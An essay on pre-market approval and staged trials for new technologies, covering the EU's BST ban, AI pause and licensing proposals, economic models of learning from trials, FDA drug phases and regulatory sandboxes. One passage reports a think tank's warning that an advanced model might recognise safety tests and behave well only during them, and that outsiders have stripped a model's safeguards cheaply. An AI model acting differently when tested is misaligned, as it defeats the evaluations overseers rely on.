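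Ron Davies, for the opposition, replied that ministers would decide the matter politically whatever the scientists concluded. The previous agriculture minister had said that March that a BST application would need "evidence of need". Davies argued that companies would be better off if the social criteria were written into the licence than if they passed the three scientific tests and then faced an unannounced fourth.

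The outcome was close to what Davies had feared. European ministers imposed a moratorium and repeatedly extended it. BioWorld reported that one extension, to the end of 1993, was based on a European Commission study of the economic effects. Monsanto's Tom McDermott told BioWorld that a ban on economic grounds would drive investment out of Europe. In 1993 the EU's veterinary medicines committee approved Monsanto's product, but ministers later extended the moratorium to the end of 1999, BioWorld reported.

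By 1999 the official reason for the ban on BST had changed. Reuters (1999) reported that the Commission wanted to renew it on animal welfare grounds, which are much closer to a safety test. The Council adopted a permanent ban that December, and it appears to still be in force. Social and economic concerns had helped to keep BST off the market for years without becoming a formal licensing criterion. The nearest thing to a fourth hurdle in EU law today is probably a 2015 directive on genetically modified crops, which lets a member state ban cultivation of an EU-approved crop for reasons other than health or environmental risk.

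The BST dispute also shows how easily people confuse benefit with need. Brian Wilson, another opposition member, called BST an answer to "a problem that does not exist", because Europe already had too much milk. But a test of need would reject any product that does an existing job more cheaply. Farmers can use a higher yield to keep fewer cows. Another speaker put the British herd at 3 million and the expected increase in yield at 10 to 20%. At 15%, farmers could have produced the same milk with about 390,000 fewer cows. The cost of the hormone, the extra feed and the harm to the cows might have cancelled out that benefit, but a milk surplus is not enough to show that.

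### What people have proposed for AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted powerful systems developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. In October 2025 the institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The signatories wanted the ban lifted only once scientists broadly agreed that development could proceed safely and the public strongly supported it.

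Others have proposed requiring approval for training runs, the months of computation that produce a new model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would start by requiring risk assessments before the largest runs. Regulators might later have to approve each run, as they already approve rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues for safety guarantees at the same stage.

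| Proposal | Where the gate stands | What someone must show | Proof of benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Before development of powerful systems | Positive effects and manageable risks | Yes, in general terms |
| 2025 statement | Before development of superintelligence | Scientific agreement on safety; public support | No, though the public may refuse |
| Malgieri and Pasquale | Before sale or use of high-risk systems | Security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness, correctability | In part |
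| Belfield | Before the largest training runs, and before release | Low risk | No |
| CFG | Before development | Safety guarantees | No |

Only the 2023 letter comes close to a full cost-benefit test. Its signatories wrote that confidence should increase with the size of a system's potential effects, but they did not specify who had to be confident or how to measure that confidence.

The reason to require approval before training is that a model can expose people to risk before its developer sells it. CFG warns that thieves could steal a dangerous model from the laboratory, that an advanced model might recognise a safety test and behave well only during it, and that outsiders have removed a model's safeguards for as little as $200. But Belfield accepts that people often learn what a model can do only after training it, so he uses computing power as a proxy for danger, with a threshold of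 10^26 operations. The developer would have to argue that a model is safe before anyone could test it.

Belfield proposes a safety case, a structured argument like those nuclear operators submit, that sets out the expected capabilities, security measures and testing plans. Engineers know what a reactor is for and the main ways it can fail. An AI developer can reasonably extrapolate from its last model if the next one is a somewhat larger version, but less so if the method is new. A regulator could accept a safety case as grounds for a cautious run with tests along the way. The case could hardly guarantee safety, and literally requiring a guarantee would be open to Wildavsky's objection to trial without error.

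Malgieri and Pasquale come closer to judging benefits, because they would license uses rather than techniques. In their main example, researchers found that people who searched online for information about Parkinson's disease tended to have slight tremors in their mouse movements. Under their scheme, a health service could get a licence to use that finding for early diagnosis, but a firm that wanted to use it to discriminate against sick people could not. They would also consider allowing facial recognition for finding terrorists but not for detecting welfare fraud. *From Transparency to Justification*, their earlier paper (2022), proposed a "presumption of unlawfulness" for high-risk models, beginning with the largest firms' most troubling practices.

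These examples work because everyone knows what the system is for. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, most of which its developer has not thought of. An authority could license the known uses one at a time, but all other uses would be illegal until someone applied, and people would need permission to look for them.

### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strict precaution, most fully in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A rule that forbids any step that might do serious harm also forbids refusing the step, because refusal has risks too, so applied consistently it rules out every option. Sunstein thinks people believe strict precaution gives guidance only because they notice some risks, usually new and vivid ones, and overlook others.

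In the Norwegian potato case, farmers spray fungicides against late blight, so an official who refuses to approve a resistant potato lets the spraying continue. If a "no risk" standard applied to both approval and refusal, neither would meet it.

A defender can reply that the law applies the rule only to new releases, so an official always knows what to do. That limit makes the rule workable but not right, because it exempts the fungicide merely for having come first.

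Asking about benefits is a better reply, because a developer who has to show net benefit can count the spraying that the potato would prevent. In this respect a net-benefit test is more lenient than a test of risk alone, though it sounds more demanding, since it lets a product with some risk pass if it removes a larger one. Norway's Act could have worked this way, and most of the 2023 committee wanted the assessment to help products forward as well as hold them back, but so far it has only held them back.

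One could also reserve strong precaution for catastrophes. Sunstein himself does this with a narrower principle, which applies when the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can assign probabilities. Supporters of the 2025 statement can rely on this principle, but they must also assume that delay does less harm than an accident would. That seems plausible if the accident could be human extinction, since most delayed benefits still arrive. But people who die waiting for a cure would not get it, and if the accident is very unlikely, their loss could outweigh the risk.

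### Who decides what people may want

A benefit test seems to let officials decide what other people are allowed to want. Nobody has to prove that society benefits from perfume or video games, and an official asked to judge benefits may well protect existing businesses. This was a real danger with BST, because a main complaint was that large farms would gain at the expense of small ones. In a standard cost-benefit calculation, much of that is a transfer, since people who buy milk gain what farmers lose when its price falls. An official who counts only the farmers' loss will rule against most inventions that lower prices.

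Leaving the decision to the market, the usual alternative, works only if buyers can tell what they are buying. During the British trials, the Milk Marketing Board mixed milk from cows treated with BST with the rest. Michael Stern, a government backbencher who doubted the need for a fourth criterion, complained in the debate recorded by Hansard that he could not find out whether his constituents in Bristol were drinking it. Cows naturally produce BST, and no test could readily identify milk from treated cows. Shoppers who objected could avoid it only by giving up milk. If the industry could have kept the milk separate, clear labels would have solved this part of the problem without any official judging whether BST was worthwhile.

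The objection is also weaker when the buyer is not the person at risk. If someone buys a product that endangers only himself, his purchase is fair evidence that he expects some good from it. If the product endangers his neighbours, an official can't infer from the purchase whether they gain enough to put up with the danger. The Michigan software is an extreme case, since the state chose to use it and the people accused as a result had no say.

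A benefit test can also avoid questions of taste by checking only what the seller claims. An official can find out whether fraud software detects fraud without deciding how much society should care about fraud. Malgieri and Pasquale's licences go further, because someone has to decide that hunting terrorists is worth the intrusion and hunting benefit cheats is not. The two scholars would accept that, and see licensing as a way for citizens to shape technology democratically. The signatories of the 2025 statement would give the public a more direct choice by making strong public support a separate condition. Officials would then not have to calculate what superintelligence is worth, but a majority could vote to expose a minority that has not agreed.

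## The case for counting what a trial would teach

A vote settles who decides, but voters still need to know something about what they are deciding, and a trial may be the only way to find out. Economists who study experimentation therefore keep the cost-benefit test but add what a trial would teach to the benefits, calling this the value of information. The test can then approve a step with poor direct prospects, or reject one with good prospects if waiting would teach people more than going ahead.

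### Why a searcher should start with the long shot

The economist Martin Weitzman worked out the basic rule in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). He imagined a searcher with several closed boxes. Opening a box costs something and reveals a prize, and the searcher keeps only the best prize found.

Suppose option A pays 100 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing, option B pays 10 for certain, and each costs 2 to try. A alone nets 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3, and B alone nets 8, so a reviewer who could approve only one would choose B. But someone who tries A first, and turns to B only if A fails, nets 5 − 2 + 0.95 × (10 − 2) = 10.6. Trying B first, then A, and keeping the better result nets 10.5, because the searcher always pays to try both. Most of the improvement over 8 therefore comes from trying A, and very little comes from the order.

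Weitzman's rule gives each option a score, z, which is the prize a searcher would already need to have in hand to be indifferent about paying to try that option. At that point, the cost of trying equals the expected gain over z. For A, 2 = 0.05 × (100 − z), so z is 60. For B, 2 = 10 − z, so z is 8. The searcher tries the option with the highest score first and stops once the best prize so far exceeds every remaining score. The ranking depends on each option's best outcomes because payoffs below z do not enter the equation. If A's failures paid 7 instead of nothing, its score would still be 60.

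The rule ignores the lower tail because a searcher can discard a bad result, as a chemist discards a useless compound. But the searcher can't discard an injury to a bystander. If each failure of A did damage worth 3 to somebody else, trying A first would net 10.6 − 0.95 × 3 = 7.75, which is worse than B alone. The rule therefore suits searches in which failures do little harm, as is usually the case in a laboratory.

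It also requires the odds of success, which the chemist with the polymer doesn't have. She can instead use a break-even analysis to calculate how likely success would have to be for the next experiment to be worth its cost. The hospital coating was worth about $2.9 million at release, or about $2.1 million when discounted at 4% over the preceding eight years. Her $40,000 experiment is worthwhile if it adds 1.9 percentage points to the chance of getting such a product, or 3.6 points if turning a success into a product would cost another $1 million, discounted to the same date. She can't prove that it will, but a reviewer can compare those figures with how often similar projects have led to anything, which is far easier than forecasting how many infections would be prevented on door handles.

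### A trial on everyone

The calculation changes once a trial can hurt people. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Joshua Gans, 2024) analyses the simplest case, with two periods and one decision-maker. If everyone uses the technology, it brings a benefit b in each period. With probability m, it is harmful and also does damage d in each period, where d is larger than b. The discount factor D is what one unit in the second period is worth in the first.

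If nobody can learn anything, the ordinary test applies, and the technology passes when b is greater than md. Now suppose that releasing it to everyone reveals by the end of the first period whether it is harmful, and that the release is reversible. The first period is worth b − md, as before. In the second, the technology stays in use only if it turned out to be harmless, which has probability 1 − m. The whole plan is worth

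b − md + D(1 − m)b

This is above zero when b + Db is greater than m(d + Db), so the plan passes when

m < (1 + D)b / (d + Db)

The January 2024 draft of Gans's paper has a minus sign in that denominator, but the payoff he derives just before the formula implies a plus. With b = 1, d = 3 and D = 0.9, the correct cut-off is a 49% chance of harm, while the printed formula gives 90%.

The ordinary test approves a technology only if its chance of being harmful is below b/d, or 33%. A technology with a 40% chance of being harmful therefore fails, since 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. Counting what the release would teach adds 0.9 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.54 and raises the total to +0.34, but only if the technology can be withdrawn. If it can't, the expected loss of 0.2 recurs in the second period, and the total is −0.2 × 1.9 = −0.38.

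Gans concludes that when people can learn about harm only by using AI, the need to learn is generally a reason to adopt it faster. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists harms such as misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers. These harms depend on how people respond, so researchers can learn little about them in a laboratory.

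His numbers give little support to small trials, however. He assumes that the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of people who use the technology, so a trial on a tenth of the population has a 10% chance of finding it. In the example, a trial that found no sign of harm could justify a wider release only if it covered at least a quarter of the population. And in his model, if a reversible technology is worth adopting at all, it is best to give it to everybody at once. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, a newspaper commentary published that June, Gans (2024) instead recommended small-scale experiments to find harms while people could still limit them. That advice is more sensible, but it needs a different assumption about detection.

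### A trial on a tenth

In the preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that the first users reveal more than later ones do. If a trial on a whole group is certain to produce information, a trial on a fraction x of the group does so with probability x^α, where α is between zero and one. They set no value for α. If it is 0.25, a trial on a tenth of the group produces information with probability 0.1^0.25, or about 56%. Doubling the trial to a fifth adds only 11 percentage points.

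This makes small trials, even permanent ones, much more attractive. Neither paper combines Gans's payoffs with this detection function, but the combination is easy to work out. In the combined example, a tenth of the population gets the same technology, with its 40% chance of harm, and can't go back. If no harm appears, everyone else gets it in the second period.

- If the technology is harmless, the trial brings 0.1 in the first period, and the full release brings 1 in the second, which is worth 0.9 now. The total is 1.0.
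- If it is harmful, full use would lose 2 per period, so the trial loses 0.2 in the first. In the second, there is a 56% chance that the regulator has seen the harm and stops there, losing another 0.2 on the people already using it. There is a 44% chance that the regulator has seen nothing and releases it to everyone, losing 2. The expected second-period loss is 0.99, worth 0.89 now, and the total loss is 1.09.

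The plan is worth 0.6 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 1.09 = +0.16. The technology is therefore worth trying on some people, even though it fails the ordinary test, releasing it to everyone permanently would be a serious mistake, and the trial is irreversible. The trial works because it is irreversible only for the people in it, and everyone else can still stay out. If no harm appears, the chance that the technology is harmful falls from 40% to 23%, below the 33% cut-off.

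The result depends heavily on α. The permanent trial breaks even when it has a 31% chance of detecting the harm, but under Gans's assumption it would have only a 10% chance. Nobody has measured α for any AI system, and nobody seems likely to soon, so the +0.16 is an illustration of what is possible, not an estimate.

Guerreiro and his coauthors treat permanence more strictly. They model an irreversible release as a single choice with no second period, so a trial can't improve any later decision. They therefore advise allowing the release only if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, which is the ordinary cost-benefit test. That is right for a technology that nobody can confine to a trial group, such as an organism that spreads by itself, but it seems too strict for one that people adopt gradually.

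The sum also doesn't show who bears the harm. If the harm falls on users, each person in the permanent trial can expect to lose 0.38, while each person outside it can expect to gain about 0.22. The total is positive because there are nine times as many people outside. A volunteer may accept that loss, with or without a fee. Somebody whose employer or government enrolled them without asking has the same complaint as the people under the flight path.

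### When it is better to wait

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that counting the value of information can also make the test stricter. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it intact. Because development is permanent, only preservation leaves the choice open. If people will learn more later, even a risk-neutral decision-maker who only compares expected benefits with expected costs will develop too readily, because that comparison leaves out the value of keeping the choice open.

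Suppose the chance of harm is 30% instead of 40%, and the other numbers stay the same. The technology now passes the ordinary test, with 1 − 0.9 = +0.1, and a permanent release to everyone is worth 0.1 × 1.9 = +0.19. But if researchers will find out by the second period whether it is harmful, whatever anyone does in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = +0.63, more than three times as much. A regulator who counted the value of information would therefore refuse, for now, a technology that an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve.

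In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI. They model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. People learn about the danger over time, and each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely.

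In their model, an industry should switch when its gain this year exceeds its expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster this year times the chance of being stuck with the technology times the loss from being stuck. Suppose the technology has a 10% chance of being disastrous and, if it is, disaster arrives at a rate of 20% a year. The chance of a disaster this year is then about 2%. An industry that would gain $10 million a year, has a 50% chance of being stuck and would lose $500 million should switch at once, because its expected loss is only $5 million (0.02 × 0.5 × $500 million). If it would lose $2 billion instead, it should wait, because its expected loss is $20 million. If its gain and loss then stay the same, it should switch once the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen to 5%, which takes just under four years without a disaster.

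Acemoglu and Lensman find that a new technology should spread gradually and, under fairly weak conditions, slowly at first and faster later. They also find that if a disaster would be very harmful, a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly after some point in time, because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities and a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions.

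The most important assumption here is that people learn at the same speed however many industries have switched, which means that waiting does not slow learning. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity and defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for some misuses. For example, a security researcher can find out whether a model writes working malware without millions of people using it. But a small trial also falls short of widespread adoption, so their defence supports a trial at least as well as it supports waiting.

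Gans calls this kind of learning "lab learning". We can add it to the earlier example by returning to a 40% chance of harm and assuming that a laboratory test could detect the harm as often as the trial on a tenth of users does.

| Plan, with a 40% chance of harm | Chance of detecting the harm | Can early users go back? | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release it | None | Nobody uses it | 0 |
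| Release to everyone | 100% | No | −0.38 |
| Release to everyone | 100% | Yes | +0.34 |
| Trial on a tenth, then release if no harm appears | 56% | No | +0.16 |
| Trial on a tenth, then release if no harm appears | 56% | Yes | +0.20 |
| Laboratory test, then release if no harm appears | 56% | Nobody is exposed yet | +0.22 |

A laboratory test is better than a trial that is equally likely to reveal a harm, because nobody gets hurt while it runs. The reversible release to everyone is better than a laboratory test only because it is certain to reveal the harm. Much of Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore about how much a laboratory test can reveal, which varies from one harm to another. Gans says that laboratory testing works well where the process under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as it mostly does for drugs and physical products. He wants better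 laboratory tests for AI, since they may be the cheapest way to learn.

Gans agrees that permanence is a reason for caution. With a 30% chance of harm and his own assumption about detection, the best permanent release in the first period goes to about 59% of people and is worth +0.28, compared with +0.19 for releasing to everyone. A regulator should release the technology to only some people, whether they expect it to be good or slightly bad. With these payoffs, a partial permanent release stops being worthwhile when the chance of harm passes about 37%, slightly above the 33% cutoff in the ordinary test.

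Economic Policy's summary draws the broader lesson that a pause makes sense only if people learn something during it, and that otherwise there is little choice but to go ahead unless one is very worried. The point about learning seems right, and anyone who proposes a pause ought to say what research will be done during it. The advice to go ahead otherwise sounds more reassuring than it should. If nobody can learn and nobody can withdraw, "very worried" means only that the chance of harm is above b/d, which is 1% when the possible damage is a hundred times the benefit.

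### Permits or taxes

If a trial is worth running, someone has to make sure that developers run one of about the right size. Economists usually prefer to tax a harm, because a developer who pays for all the damage has as much reason as anyone to avoid it. Guerreiro and his coauthors agree that this works if developers and society hold the same beliefs about the risk. But they think developers tend to be more optimistic than society, and that nobody else can observe by how much.

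Suppose a product offers a benefit of 1, which its developer can charge for, but could cause damage of 3. Society puts the chance of harm at 40%, and the developer puts it at 10%. If the developer has to pay for any damage, it expects to pay 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so it releases the product to everyone at once, although society expects damage of 1.2. The regulator could charge four times the damage, so that this developer also expects to pay 1.2. But a developer who shares society's estimate would then expect to pay 4.8 and would give up a trial worth running.

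A tax charged in advance, based on the harm the regulator expects, avoids part of the problem because the developer's guess about immediate damage no longer affects what it pays. But an optimistic developer still overestimates the chance that its product will pass the trial and go on general sale, so it overvalues the trial and runs one that is too large. To correct for that, the regulator would need to know the developer's beliefs, and a developer who had to report them would pretend to be more pessimistic than it was to get a lower tax.

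Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a permit in two stages. First the regulator either allows full release or limits the product to a set number of trial users, much as a regulatory sandbox does in finance. After the trial, the regulator approves general release or orders the product's withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the regulator does, so the limit applies equally to all of them, however optimistic they are. Products that carry little uncertainty skip the trial. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), which describes an earlier version of the model, Rebelo compares testing every trivial change to repeating a clinical trial because someone changed the colour of an aspirin pill.

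This is a good argument against a simple tax per user, but it doesn't show that regulators judge risks better than developers do. Guerreiro and his coauthors measure social welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so in their model those beliefs can't be mistaken. Suppose the developer's 10% was the right figure. A permanent release to everyone would then have been worth 1.33, and the trial on a tenth only 0.79, so the regulator's mistake would have reduced the value by 0.54. They also leave out any fixed cost of running a trial, which matters most to small developers. They note that a tax would work as well as a permit if it confiscated the revenue of any developer who exceeded the limit, but that seems closer to a penalty than a tax.

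Other models support the use of taxes or liability. Acemoglu and Lensman find that taxes can produce the best path if each industry has its own rate. Where that is impossible, they would ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough. The firms in their model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, a problem a tax can fix. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, concludes that liability after the fact works better than prior restrictions in many situations.

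Guerreiro and his coauthors accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides broadly agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. They think permits work better when people disagree widely about the risk, when damages could exceed what a developer can pay, or when nobody can trace a harm to a particular model. Wide disagreement is almost guaranteed at the exploratory stage, which favours permits. But regulators also have the least evidence for their own estimates at that stage, so the limit on trial users will be partly a guess.

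### What a trial can miss

All the trials above teach something because the harm appears while they are running. Guerreiro and his coauthors make this assumption explicitly. In their model, short-run harm equals long-run harm plus a random error that averages zero, so trials don't systematically understate the harm. This assumption doesn't fit harms that build up over time. Asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure, so a two-year trial of asbestos insulation would have shown that it was cheap and didn't burn, but not that it caused disease.

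Suppose the regulator thinks that the permanent trial on a tenth of users has a 56% chance of revealing the harm, but the real chance is zero. No harm appears, the regulator releases the technology to everyone, and the plan is worth −0.20 instead of +0.16. The regulator has learned nothing from the trial and has approved a release that the ordinary test would have stopped. Before counting a trial's lessons as a benefit, a regulator therefore needs a reason to think that the feared harm would show up in the time available.

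Some harms also appear only at scale. One student who uses AI for essays may learn less, but the effect on schools depends on what teachers and employers do once most students use it. Gans uses education to argue for faster adoption, since a laboratory can't reproduce those reactions. A small trial can't either. Learning about such harms by doing requires exposing much of the population, and the argument for going ahead then relies almost entirely on being able to reverse course.

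Even when a harm occurs during a trial, somebody has to notice it. Gans describes his rule for updating beliefs as "no news is good news". That is correct in his model because the regulator knows how likely a harm is to come to light. Outside the model, no news may mean only that nobody looked, or that the developer looked and withheld the results.

Guerreiro and his coauthors handle this better in one respect. In their model, a trial either produces information or fails to, everyone can tell which, and a failed trial doesn't change anyone's beliefs. If a trial on a tenth of users worked like that, and settled the question whenever it produced information, the regulator would keep everyone else out after a failed trial, and the permanent trial would be worth +0.24 instead of +0.16. The improvement comes entirely from knowing when a trial has produced no information. A regulator therefore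 has good reason to require developers to plan what they will measure before a trial, and to publish inconclusive results.

The case for a small trial also depends on its doing little damage. In these models, harm rises in proportion to the number of users, so a tenth of the users means a tenth of the harm. But a pathogen that escapes from a trial, or software that copies itself, can do harm far beyond the trial's users. If a trial on a tenth of users could do all the damage of a full release, it would bring a benefit of 0.1 and an expected loss of 1.2 in the first period. Even if it then revealed the truth for certain and the harm stopped at once, the plan would be worth 0.1 − 1.2 + 0.54 = −0.56. For such dangers, only learning in a secure laboratory helps.

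### Whether anyone would act on the result

The reversible release to everyone was worth +0.34 on the assumption that withdrawal always works. The plan breaks even if withdrawal has a 53% chance of working. That isn't a demanding threshold, but withdrawal takes more than the technical ability to switch the product off. The regulator also needs the legal power and political support to take it away from people who like it, and the Replika users in Italy showed how distressing that loss can be after only a short time.

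Kellogg Insight says that withdrawing ChatGPT's underlying method would be nearly impossible because so many open-source applications already contain it. That seems right about the method but less so about the product, which OpenAI could quickly switch off. OpenAI could do nothing, however, about copies of similar models on other people's computers. A regulator who grants a trial because it is reversible should therefore find out exactly which part can be reversed.

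Developers can also abuse the argument, since people learn something from almost any release. Information improves a decision only if some result would change that decision. If a developer will put the technology on general sale whatever the trial shows, and the regulator will allow it, the trial's value of information is zero. The ordinary test then applies, and the technology in the example scores −0.2. A regulator can easily check for this by asking the developer, before the trial starts, which result would make it stop.

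## The case for asking more as exposure grows

A regulator can apply a cost-benefit test more than once, and ask for more evidence each time a product is about to reach more people. Supporters of this approach think the useful dispute is about how much a developer should have to show at each level of exposure, not about whether to have a test.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the hospital coating gives a serious allergy to 1 in every 100 people who touch it. If only the chemist and two colleagues touch it, the expected number of allergies is 0.0015. That number rises to 0.1 in a trial on a ward with 200 patients, and to 250 in hospitals that treat 500,000 patients. A $1 million allergy study would therefore be far too expensive before the first experiment, but cheap before general sale. It would also be hard to design earlier, because nobody would know who would touch the coating or how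 often.

### How a drug reaches the market in the United States

Part 312 of the US drug regulations, available online as eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, governs the testing of unapproved drugs on people. Before the first human dose, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results, a description of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the FDA objects. The FDA can stop the trial with a clinical hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk or if the company has sent too little information to judge the risk.

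Trials then usually go through three phases, which may overlap, as eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* explains. In Phase 1, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), researchers study what the body does with the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. They look for early evidence of effectiveness only "if possible".

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires the FDA to concentrate on safety when it reviews Phase 1 trials. In Phases 2 and 3, the FDA must also assess the trials' scientific quality and whether they are likely to yield data that could support approval. It can stop a Phase 2 or 3 trial if the design is clearly too poor to meet the trial's aims. A company therefore doesn't have to prove that a drug works before giving it to thousands of people, but it must show that the trial could show whether it works.

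| Stage | Usual number of people | What the company must show | What it must show about benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human dose and Phase 1 | 20 to 80 | Risks are not unreasonable | Nothing to the FDA |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | The same, and a sound trial design | That the trial can detect one |
| Phase 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | The same, with early signs that the drug works | That the trial can measure it |
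| Marketing | Anyone with a prescription | Safety and substantial evidence of effectiveness | That it is real and outweighs the risks |

The first row needs a qualification, because an ethics committee must also find the risks reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the knowledge the trial should produce. But a harmless but useless drug does not have to fail until marketing approval, when the 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness applies. Even then, the FDA weighs benefit against risk more narrowly than a full cost-benefit test would, since it leaves out the drug's price and does not generally require the drug to be better than existing ones.

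The FDA has recently relaxed some of its evidence requirements without changing this order. In April 2025 it announced a plan to replace much animal testing with computer models and tests on human cells, starting with monoclonal antibodies. That November its leaders described how treatments tailored to very few patients could be approved based on a known biological cause and success in several consecutive patients. In February 2026 they said the default requirement for approval would become one good trial plus confirmatory evidence, instead of the traditional two trials.

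The last change could matter a great deal. At the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials. Confirmatory evidence should offset some of the added risk of relying on one trial, but how much depends on what evidence the FDA accepts. In return, patients get useful drugs sooner, and companies can afford to test more of them.

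### Lighter rules for research on chemicals

Chemicals law also requires less of researchers than of sellers. A US company normally has to notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical. The agency then decides whether the chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and since 2016 it has had to do so without considering costs or other factors unrelated to risk. This is a safety test, so the company never has to show that the chemical is useful.

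The Toxic Substances Control Act exempts small quantities of a chemical that a company makes solely for research and development. "Small" means no more than the research reasonably needs, so there is no fixed limit in kilograms. A technically qualified person must supervise the work, and the company must warn those involved of any health risk it has reason to suspect. It must also review what it knows about the substance to decide whether a warning is needed, unless the substance stays in laboratories whose staff handle it with the care due to a chemical of unknown toxicity. The chemist with the polymer could therefore begin at once, provided she treated it as potentially dangerous.

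REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, requires companies to register substances they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. Its exemption for product and process-oriented research covers pilot plants and production trials, including trials "to test the fields of application of the substance", so it can apply to companies that are still finding out what a substance is for.

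The company has to notify the European Chemicals Agency and wait two weeks. The exemption lasts five years and covers only the quantity needed for the research, and only the company and customers it has named may use the substance. The agency can require that trained staff handle the substance under controlled conditions, that none of it reaches the public, and that the company collects what is left over. To get an extension, usually of up to five more years, the company must show that its research programme justifies one.

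Both exemptions depend on containment, and neither requires a forecast of benefits. They suit substances that stay where researchers put them. Quantity is only a rough guide to exposure, because a few grams of a substance that persists and spreads could do more harm than a tonne of one that breaks down in a day.

### Van de Poel's conditions

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel applies similar thinking to technology in general. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he argues that introducing a technology people have little experience with amounts to an experiment on society, and he lists sixteen conditions for running one responsibly. Many concern harm and learning. For example, there should be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge, and those in charge should monitor the results, contain the hazards, expand deliberately and be willing to stop. Others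 protect the people affected, who should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw.

Only one condition directly requires a benefit. It must be reasonable to expect the experiment to do society some good. Two others concern who benefits. Hazards and benefits should be distributed fairly, and vulnerable people should either be left out of the experiment, receive extra protection or benefit particularly from the technology.

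A reasonable expectation is much less than proof, and van de Poel doesn't require the benefits to exceed the costs. The chemist could probably meet van de Poel's condition by pointing to how often similar materials have proved useful. The framework is less helpful when conditions conflict. A technology might be well contained but hard to withdraw from, and the list gives a regulator no weights for deciding whether that is acceptable.

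### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a limited trial of a new product on real customers, under a regulator's supervision and often with some rules suspended. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) credits the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with creating the first one in 2016. A trial typically lasts about six months, with a cap on customers or deposits. The FCA applies a benefit test even to these small trials, but applicants can pass it with a plausible account of how consumers would benefit.

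Sandboxes have spread quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of 31 national AI sandboxes. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave every member state until August 2026 to have one running. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), national authorities must report each year on incidents and lessons, and supporters hope these reports will improve the rules.

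There is little evidence that sandboxes work. One study found that firms in the UK sandbox went on to raise 15% more capital. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, accepts that they help the firms that take part, but says that existing evidence doesn't show whether anyone else gains from the resulting innovations or whether regulators regulate better afterwards. A sandbox that suspends consumer protections also differs from a drug trial, where the FDA adds supervision without taking protections away from the volunteers.

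### When to stop, wait or proceed

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) offers a theory of why limited trials make sense. Its model comes from signal detection theory, which describes how to make decisions from noisy evidence. A regulator tests a product and gets a score, which averages 0 for harmless products and d for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The larger d is, the better the test separates the two groups.

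Let p be the chance that the product is harmful, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed harm. The ratio of the two expected costs is

R = (1 − p)F / pM

and the regulator minimises the expected cost of error by stopping any product that scores above

d/2 + ln(R)/d

The technology from the previous section has a 40% chance of harm, a false alarm costs 1 and a missed harm costs 2, so R is 0.75. If d is 1, the cut-off is 0.21, and the regulator stops 79% of harmful products and 42% of harmless ones. If a missed harm cost 1,000 instead, the cut-off would fall to −6. Practically every product scores higher than that, so the regulator should stop the product without waiting for the test. If R is very large, the regulator should let the product proceed without waiting for the test.

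Kaivanto identifies these extremes with the weak precautionary principle and a weak "innovation principle", and argues that a regulator can consistently hold both. For cases between the extremes, he recommends waiting and monitoring. His model covers a single decision, so it shows only that the test result matters in the middle range. The advice to wait is a reasonable interpretation of that finding.

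The middle range widens as the evidence improves. With the tolerance Kaivanto uses in his illustrations, it runs from an R of about 0.04 to about 23 when d is 1. When d is 0.1, the test is almost worthless. The range shrinks to between about 0.76 and 1.3, and the regulator should stop the technology in the example whatever it scores. Regulators usually have evidence this weak at the exploratory stage, so the decision depends almost entirely on F and M, which Kaivanto expects interest groups to dispute.

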